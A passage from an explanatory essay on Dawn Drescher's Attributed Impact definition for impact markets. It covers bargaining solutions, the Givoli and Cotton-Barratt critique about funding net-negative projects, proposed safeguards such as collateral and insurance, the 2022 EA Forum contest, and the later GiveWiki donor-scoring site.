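Suppose conservationists and animal advocates can agree on a deal worth 75 units to each. Either side could also have 100 if the other got nothing, and the two sides can mix deals. All three rules pick 75 each. Then the market grows, which keeps every old deal possible and adds one that gives the conservationists 100 and the advocates 70. The Nash solution switches to the new deal, because 100 × 70 = 7,000 is the largest product available. The advocates lose 5 units even though both sides have more options than before. The Kalai solution instead gives each side about 77.

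Drescher thinks a rule that can do this will be hard to accept in a rapidly growing market, so she preferred Kalai to Nash. She objects to Kalai–Smorodinsky because removing a deal nobody would have chosen can change the result. Kalai–Smorodinsky can also fail the test she applied to Nash. If both sides can get up to 50 at the same time, and a new deal would give one side 100 and the other nothing, its solution moves from 50 each to about 67 and 33.

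Drescher acknowledges that the Kalai solution has a weakness too, because it depends on the units in which each side measures its gains. If the advocates switch to units a tenth of the size, their gains look ten times as large, and the rule gives them much less. The other two rules don't have this problem, which seems serious here because moral views have no common unit.

Drescher says she hadn't thought about the choice in detail, but that naming no rule seems worse than naming one at random. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives some support for this. In one of its games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays 2 each. If one player wants the highest total and the other cares most about whoever gets less, they choose different options and get nothing. Learning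 algorithms that couldn't adapt to a different idea of fairness often failed to cooperate in such games, and those that could did significantly better.

If the aim is agreement, however, Kalai may be the wrong rule. Absent parties can't read Drescher's definition, so buyers should assume whatever rule those parties would probably arrive at independently. Treutlein argues that this is more likely to be a rule economists have already derived from plausible axioms, and suggests Nash. One of Nash's axioms is that changing the units shouldn't change the deal, which rules out Kalai.

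All three rules measure gains relative to what happens without a deal, and Treutlein leaves open what that is when nobody is actually negotiating. Each party might simply pursue its own goals, or it might do whatever would strengthen its bargaining position, in which case the compromise can be worse than no cooperation at all. Drescher seems to use two different starting points. Her commentary on moral trade compares the project with an imaginary world where everyone is on their own, but the baseline clause refers to an ordinary world, where people already cooperate a great deal. The ordinary world seems safer because a single party can't easily change it by making threats.

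### Disputed pins and auction prices

Even buyers who accept the whole definition can disagree about what a certificate is worth. In Drescher's example of the 500 animal rights pins, most investors dismiss the issuer's donation because they think it replaced money from the charity's corporate partners. They value the message more, especially since well-known members of the community designed the pins, a fact the issuer didn't mention. One investor bets against the certificate because photos show five designs, which means the pins reached only 100 people if every buyer took a full set.

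Drescher uses the example to show that a certificate can have value even if the issuer and the buyers disagree about why. She also points out that the investor can profit only because the photos will persuade others. Someone who knows better than the market but can't convince anyone gains nothing. But the example conflicts slightly with her baseline, because a stranger to the case wouldn't know how this charity's corporate partners set their budgets.

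Attributed Impact has no unit for settling such disputes. Drescher mentions that people could compare projects against a benchmark, such as a dollar given through GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. She didn't attempt this, because she thinks auctions can set prices without it. In her example of the growing prize pool, researchers might receive $30,000 for each submission, and experts might conclude years later that the work had created $30 billion in benefits. She doesn't mind the difference as long as the researchers are willing to work for $30,000.

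But it does conflict with her aim for investors to value impact in proportion to the gains from moral trade. The price in such an auction depends partly on how many people can do the work and how little they will accept, so two projects may sell for the same amount even if one has a thousand times the impact of the other. Auction prices also cannot provide the common unit that the Kalai solution needs, because many of the parties whose gains it compares, such as the prey animals, have no money to bid.

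## Whether buyers would follow the definition

Attributed Impact only works if buyers choose to use it, but the first readers of Drescher's essay hardly discussed whether buyers would. The essay received 11 comments on the EA Forum, some of them her own replies. Most were friendly, and people mainly thanked her, reported broken links or asked about a diagram of another organisation's funding scheme. One reader asked whether Attributed Impact was basically the moral gain from trade, as judged by everyone affected, and Drescher said it pretty much was.

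Three months later, Givoli and Cotton-Barratt published a critique, *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. Their main worry about the definition is that too many people would have to follow it. Retro funders would need to know it, want to apply it and be able to do so. Some will probably use a simpler rule, such as buying impact they like. Drescher had hoped her definition would spread by itself, but the critics expect the simpler rule to spread instead because it is easier to explain and more appealing. People who build impact markets also have a reason to promote the simpler rule if they want more users.

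Choosing and training the first retro funders carefully may not help much if anyone can join them later. The critics were particularly worried that someone could sell the impact of persuading rich but careless people to become retro funders. Drescher agreed that outreach was a bad fit for certificates.

The critics saw a similar problem for the founders of an impact market. They might sell their own impact for a fortune if the market does a lot of good, without risking a fortune if it does great harm. Givoli and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted funders to pay for the founders' work only in advance. The Impact Markets team answered that it would never enter its own certificates in a contest it was judging, and that it was open to staying out of other contests too. But it opposed a general ban on rewarding work on impact markets, because it was already offering rewards to people who solved problems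 facing such markets.

### The most generous buyer sets the price

If 99 retro funders think a project was reckless but one is willing to pay $1 million for its impact certificate, the certificate can still sell for $1 million. The 99 can refuse to buy, but that doesn't lower the price, just as people who dislike a painting can't make it cheaper at an auction.

The same is true before anyone knows who the buyers will be. Givoli used OpenAI as an example, without claiming that it was harmful. Imagine that everyone in effective altruism had thought it a bad idea to create OpenAI, but that investors saw a 10% chance that some future retro funder would pay $1 billion for its certificates. Leaving aside interest, the certificates would have been worth

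0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million,

and the market would probably have helped to fund the company.

In an earlier exchange about Drescher's draft, Givoli worked out what it would take for the definition to make a harmful project's certificates ten times cheaper than they would be without it. Investors would have to see less than a 10% chance that even one relevant retro funder will later judge the project's ex ante impact to be high. This is hard to ensure if the number of funders can grow. Suppose, for illustration, that each funder independently has a 2% chance of making this mistake. With five funders, the chance that at least one makes it is just under 10%. With 100 funders it is 87%, and the definition hardly lowers the price. Real funders talk to each other and share many opinions, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise as more funders joined.

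Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, since a bad project needs only one funder who believes in it. Givoli and Cotton-Barratt think impact markets make this much worse because a reckless project may turn out well by luck, and hindsight bias then makes it more likely that some funder will misjudge how it looked at the start.

The argument assumes that the careless funder has enough money. Someone who can spend $10,000 can't support a price of $1 billion. Drescher thought that the market would be more or less safe as long as careful funders held most of the capital, because most issuers and investors would then try to please them. That seems right about most projects, but harmful ones could still be profitable. Having less of the capital would only limit how many of them careless funders could pay for.

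### How well Drescher's replies answer the critics

Drescher responded to the objection that the definition is too complex by saying that most effective altruists already find the idea behind it obvious. She also offered a short version, in which an action must seem morally good, positive-sum and non-risky before it takes place. This is easy enough to remember, but it reads as a test of whether an action qualifies, not as a limit on what its certificate is worth. It also doesn't address funders who have never heard of the definition or don't care about it.

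Drescher's second reply was that the danger already exists. Anyone with money and a large Twitter following can offer a reward for something reckless, and prize committees can misjudge the risks contestants took. She compared her market to a bazaar whose owner worries about thieves selling stolen goods. If security measures make the bazaar less convenient for thieves than the alternatives, the thieves will sell elsewhere, and the bazaar won't increase theft.

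Givoli objected that the people at risk of funding harmful projects are ordinary investors and well-meaning funders, not a separate group of thieves. Most of them would not use Twitter to fund projects retroactively if the market didn't exist, and there was no large retroactive scheme for work on existential risk that they could have used instead. A successful market might also inspire less careful competitors. Givoli's argument seems stronger. Drescher's market might be safer than other risky prizes that already exist, but that doesn't show that adding it would make the world safer.

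Her third reply is stronger. She doubted that investors would put much money into a project just because an unknown funder might one day buy it. She compared such investors to people who buy thousands of domain names hoping to resell a few, and so pay very little for each. They might have to wait five or 20 years, while giving up the 10–30% a year that she thought they could earn elsewhere without risk. At 10% a year, a one-in-ten chance of $1 billion is worth about $62 million today if the wait is five years, and about $15 million if it is 20. At 30%, those figures fall to about $27 million and $500,000.

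Givoli's example avoids this discount by assuming that the funder pays interest on top of the $1 billion. Drescher's rates also look very high for riskless investments. Still, waiting makes speculation on distant buyers less attractive, which should protect against harmful projects that are expensive to run but offers little protection against cheap ones. Givoli gave the example of a forum post with an important new insight into how to build advanced AI. Its author can't easily make money from it today, and would need hardly any investment to write it.

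The team's final safeguard was its control over the market, an ordinary web application that it could shut down at any time. It could also hide individual certificates or approve each one before publication, and it offered the two critics places on a curation committee. Givoli pointed out that closing a market could wipe out the holdings of people who had spent time and money on them, so the people in charge would hesitate to do it. Drescher thought the team could finish the current prize rounds, accept no new certificates and let people keep their records. Givoli answered that those records would make it easier for another team to open a replacement.

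### Projects that nobody can judge in advance

Givoli doubts that buyers could apply the definition to many projects on existential risk, even if they all wanted to. In Givoli's view, most projects with a substantial chance of preventing a catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. It is very hard to say whether such a project is good or bad on balance, because so many considerations matter and some of them are still unknown. For example, publishing a list of the most dangerous experiments in virology might help people stop them, but might also draw the wrong people's attention to them.

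This is a serious problem for a rule that depends on the sign of the ex ante estimate. If competent people can't agree whether a project's expected value is plus 50 or minus 50, some funders will sincerely estimate plus 50, and investors need only one such funder to buy their certificates. Retro funders also can't easily learn from their mistakes, because it often remains unclear for years whether a project reduced the risk.

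Drescher found Givoli's view unusual. She can think of several ways a typical EA Forum post might help and few ways it might do harm. She also argued that this kind of uncertainty affects grants and prizes just as much. It does, but a grantmaker who can't tell whether a project is harmful can turn it down and, unlike an investor in an impact market, has no financial reason to look for somebody who will approve it.

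One commenter who had argued for going ahead changed their mind after Givoli asked them to consider a post about AI that turns out to have an enormous effect, good or bad. Givoli thought almost all alignment researchers would put the chance that the effect is extremely harmful above 10%, yet a simple impact market would treat that outcome as worth zero. Another commenter suggested that impact markets exclude work on existential risk and focus on other public goods, such as education and mental health. This seems sensible, since existential risk is where the definition is least reliable and mistakes would do the most harm.

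### Other safeguards

Drescher told Givoli that safeguards might reduce the risk from 50% to 1% or 0.1% but never to zero, so she planned several safeguards besides the definition. Curators would decide which certificates, issuers, investors and funders to admit. Auditors would check that nobody had sold the same impact twice and that the work had taken place. Anyone who exposed a harmful or fraudulent certificate could sell the impact of doing so.

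She also designed a "pot", a shared fund that would act as a retro funder. Certificate holders pay into it and name the project they are betting on. If a jury of experienced altruists later approves the project, the pot buys shares from those holders, buying more from those who hold more and have bet more. If two investors each hold $1,000 of a certificate and have bet $100 and $300 on it, a quarter of the pot's spending goes to the first and three quarters to the second. The pot would grow with the market, so careless newcomers would find it harder to outspend. But it can't stop them from buying certificates for projects the jury rejects, and Drescher feared that if she made contributions compulsory, people who disliked the jury would set up a rival platform.

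Givoli's objection to short selling holds only while a lucky success can sell for a high price. If every buyer followed Attributed Impact, short sellers could profit from betting against harmful projects. Short selling can therefore reinforce the definition where buyers already use it, but can't replace it.

In the comments on the critique, a user called Harsimony proposed collateral. A project that wants retroactive funding deposits money at the start, and a retro funder can destroy the deposit if the project turns out to have done harm. Take a project that costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of selling for $1 million, and suppose that it does harm in the other 90% of cases. Investors expect to make $50,000, so a deposit of about $56,000 is enough to put them off:

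0.1 × $1,000,000 − $50,000 − 0.9 × $56,000 ≈ −$400.

The deposit can be much smaller than the harm because the harm is so likely. If the project usually fails harmlessly and has a 1% chance of disaster, the deposit has to exceed $5 million. Few good projects could afford that, and someone would have to estimate the danger in advance to set the amount.

Other commenters preferred insurance. Issuers would have to buy a policy that pays for any harm they cause, and a trusted board would assess the harm afterwards. Insurers would have a reason to estimate the risk correctly, and the board would need to look only at harmful cases. Suppose Bob's project has an even chance of saving one person or killing two. A fair premium would equal the cost of one death, but Bob could expect to earn only the value of half a life saved, so he wouldn't go ahead. But Bob has to buy the policy before he starts,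 because once the project has succeeded there is no risk left to insure. Few people who start a project today expect to sell its impact later.

Drescher loved the insurance idea, partly because it might give auditors better incentives. Insurance addresses the distribution mismatch more directly than her definition does, since investors would pay for harm. If nobody could sell without insurance, careless buyers also couldn't undermine it. One commenter expected traders to move to an exchange with no such requirements, and another replied that altruistic buyers wouldn't follow them. But no insurer could pay for human extinction, so for the worst risks the market would still depend on someone judging them in advance.

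### The 2022 forum contest

The team was already running a small test when the critique appeared. In a prize contest for EA Forum posts, Drescher and Brooks offered to spend about $10,000 on the impact of posts written in May and June 2022. The stated goal was to "Pay for outcomes, not for promises." Attributed Impact applied to the contest, but the announcement mentioned it under "Other less important details", after a note that entrants didn't have to read further.

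Givoli objected that readers would conclude that retro funders simply buy results they like. Drescher replied that the team's longer explanations got very little engagement, and that shopping for groceries would be terrible if every customer first had to understand harvests and warehouses. She then told anyone thinking of entering that the ex ante expected value was "the ceiling of any potential future valuation", however well a post turned out.

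Drescher had good reasons for keeping the announcement simple, but Givoli and Cotton-Barratt gave the same reasons for expecting the definition to lose out. If even its author puts it in the small print to attract entrants, less committed organisers will probably leave it out.

In *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*, Dawn Drescher later described how the judges set their prices. They estimated how much money and time it would have taken to find someone and pay them to write a post as good, then offered to buy 20% of each winning post at that valuation. She doesn't mention a separate ex ante estimate or a comparison between two figures. The judges did consider risk, spending a few extra hours on one post before deciding that it was probably good in expectation, and excluding another because Drescher leaned slightly towards thinking it harmful. In practice, they seem to have used expected harm to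 decide which posts qualified and replacement cost to set the price.

The contest couldn't show how investors would behave, because the team had ruled out advance investment for legal reasons. It also had a small, known group of buyers, so nobody could speculate on careless funders who might arrive later. The main disappointment was that only three of the 20 valid entries were new posts. The other authors had written theirs before the prize could have influenced them. Drescher concluded that impact markets need early investment to show that retro funders are paying for work that wouldn't have happened anyway.

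### Other impact markets

Scott Alexander discussed the critique in *Impact Markets* while planning a funding round for readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He gave the example that an investor who cares only about money would still fund a malaria cure with a 25% chance of giving everyone cancer. He accepted that retro funders should take such dangers into account, but noted that this weakens the case for impact markets.

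Alexander didn't propose a ceiling on a project's value, and he left the choice of valuation method to the funders. One method he suggested was to ask what they would have paid in advance for a project, "knowing that it would succeed as much as it did". This is nearly the opposite of Attributed Impact, because it includes the result in the earlier estimate. Manifund, a funding platform, later ran rounds with impact certificates for Alexander's readers. There is no known evidence that the judges capped a project's value at its ex ante impact.

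The same goes for hypercerts, a standard format, used mostly on blockchains, for recording who did what work and who owns the impact. In *Defining Impact Funding Systems (IFSs)*, part of the hypercerts documentation, "scouts" evaluate a project's potential before the work and "auditors" evaluate its impact afterwards. A funder could easily take the lower of the two figures, but the guide contains no rule to do so.

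### From certificates to donor scores

Drescher's project gradually moved away from certificates. In her response to Alexander's essay, she said a certificate conveys a "right to retroactive funding", a claim to part of whatever a retroactive funder decides to pay. She wanted to leave any deeper meaning to philosophers. She still cited Attributed Impact as her answer to the lack of moral trade. But on this account, the definition is a policy that a funder may adopt, and the certificate is valid even if no funder adopts it.

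Certificates then ran into legal trouble, especially in the United States, and in January 2023 the team began building a system that ranked donors instead. This became GiveWiki, a site that recommends AI safety projects. In *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, a talk from 2023, Drescher explains that donors earn points for giving early, giving a lot and choosing projects that evaluators later rate highly. Donors with high scores have more influence on the site's recommendations. At the time, the site listed 46 projects, and 38 donors with a combined budget of $391,000 had expressed interest.

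The scoring system Drescher describes has no ex ante limit, so a donor could back a reckless project, see it succeed by luck and rise in the ranking. The team still listed the definition among its remedies for risk in April 2023, but said it would help only to the extent that people adopted it. Donors also had less to gain from gambling than investors would, since they could earn influence and perhaps a prize but had nothing to resell.

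One advantage of scores over certificates is that scores can fall below zero. The team told evaluators to rate a harmful project by how much they would pay to undo it. If donors lost points for such projects, they would share in the harm as well as the success, and the distribution mismatch would be smaller. The team doesn't seem to have explained whether donors would lose points.

GiveWiki never attracted enough users to test this. Drescher wrote in 2024 that most of the grantmakers she had been in touch with lost their funding in November 2022, and that many smaller donors could find good projects without help. She planned to keep the site running until grantmakers again had more money than they could easily allocate. There is no known later account of these plans, so it is unclear whether GiveWiki is still active in 2026, or whether anyone has priced a project by Attributed Impact since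 the forum contest.
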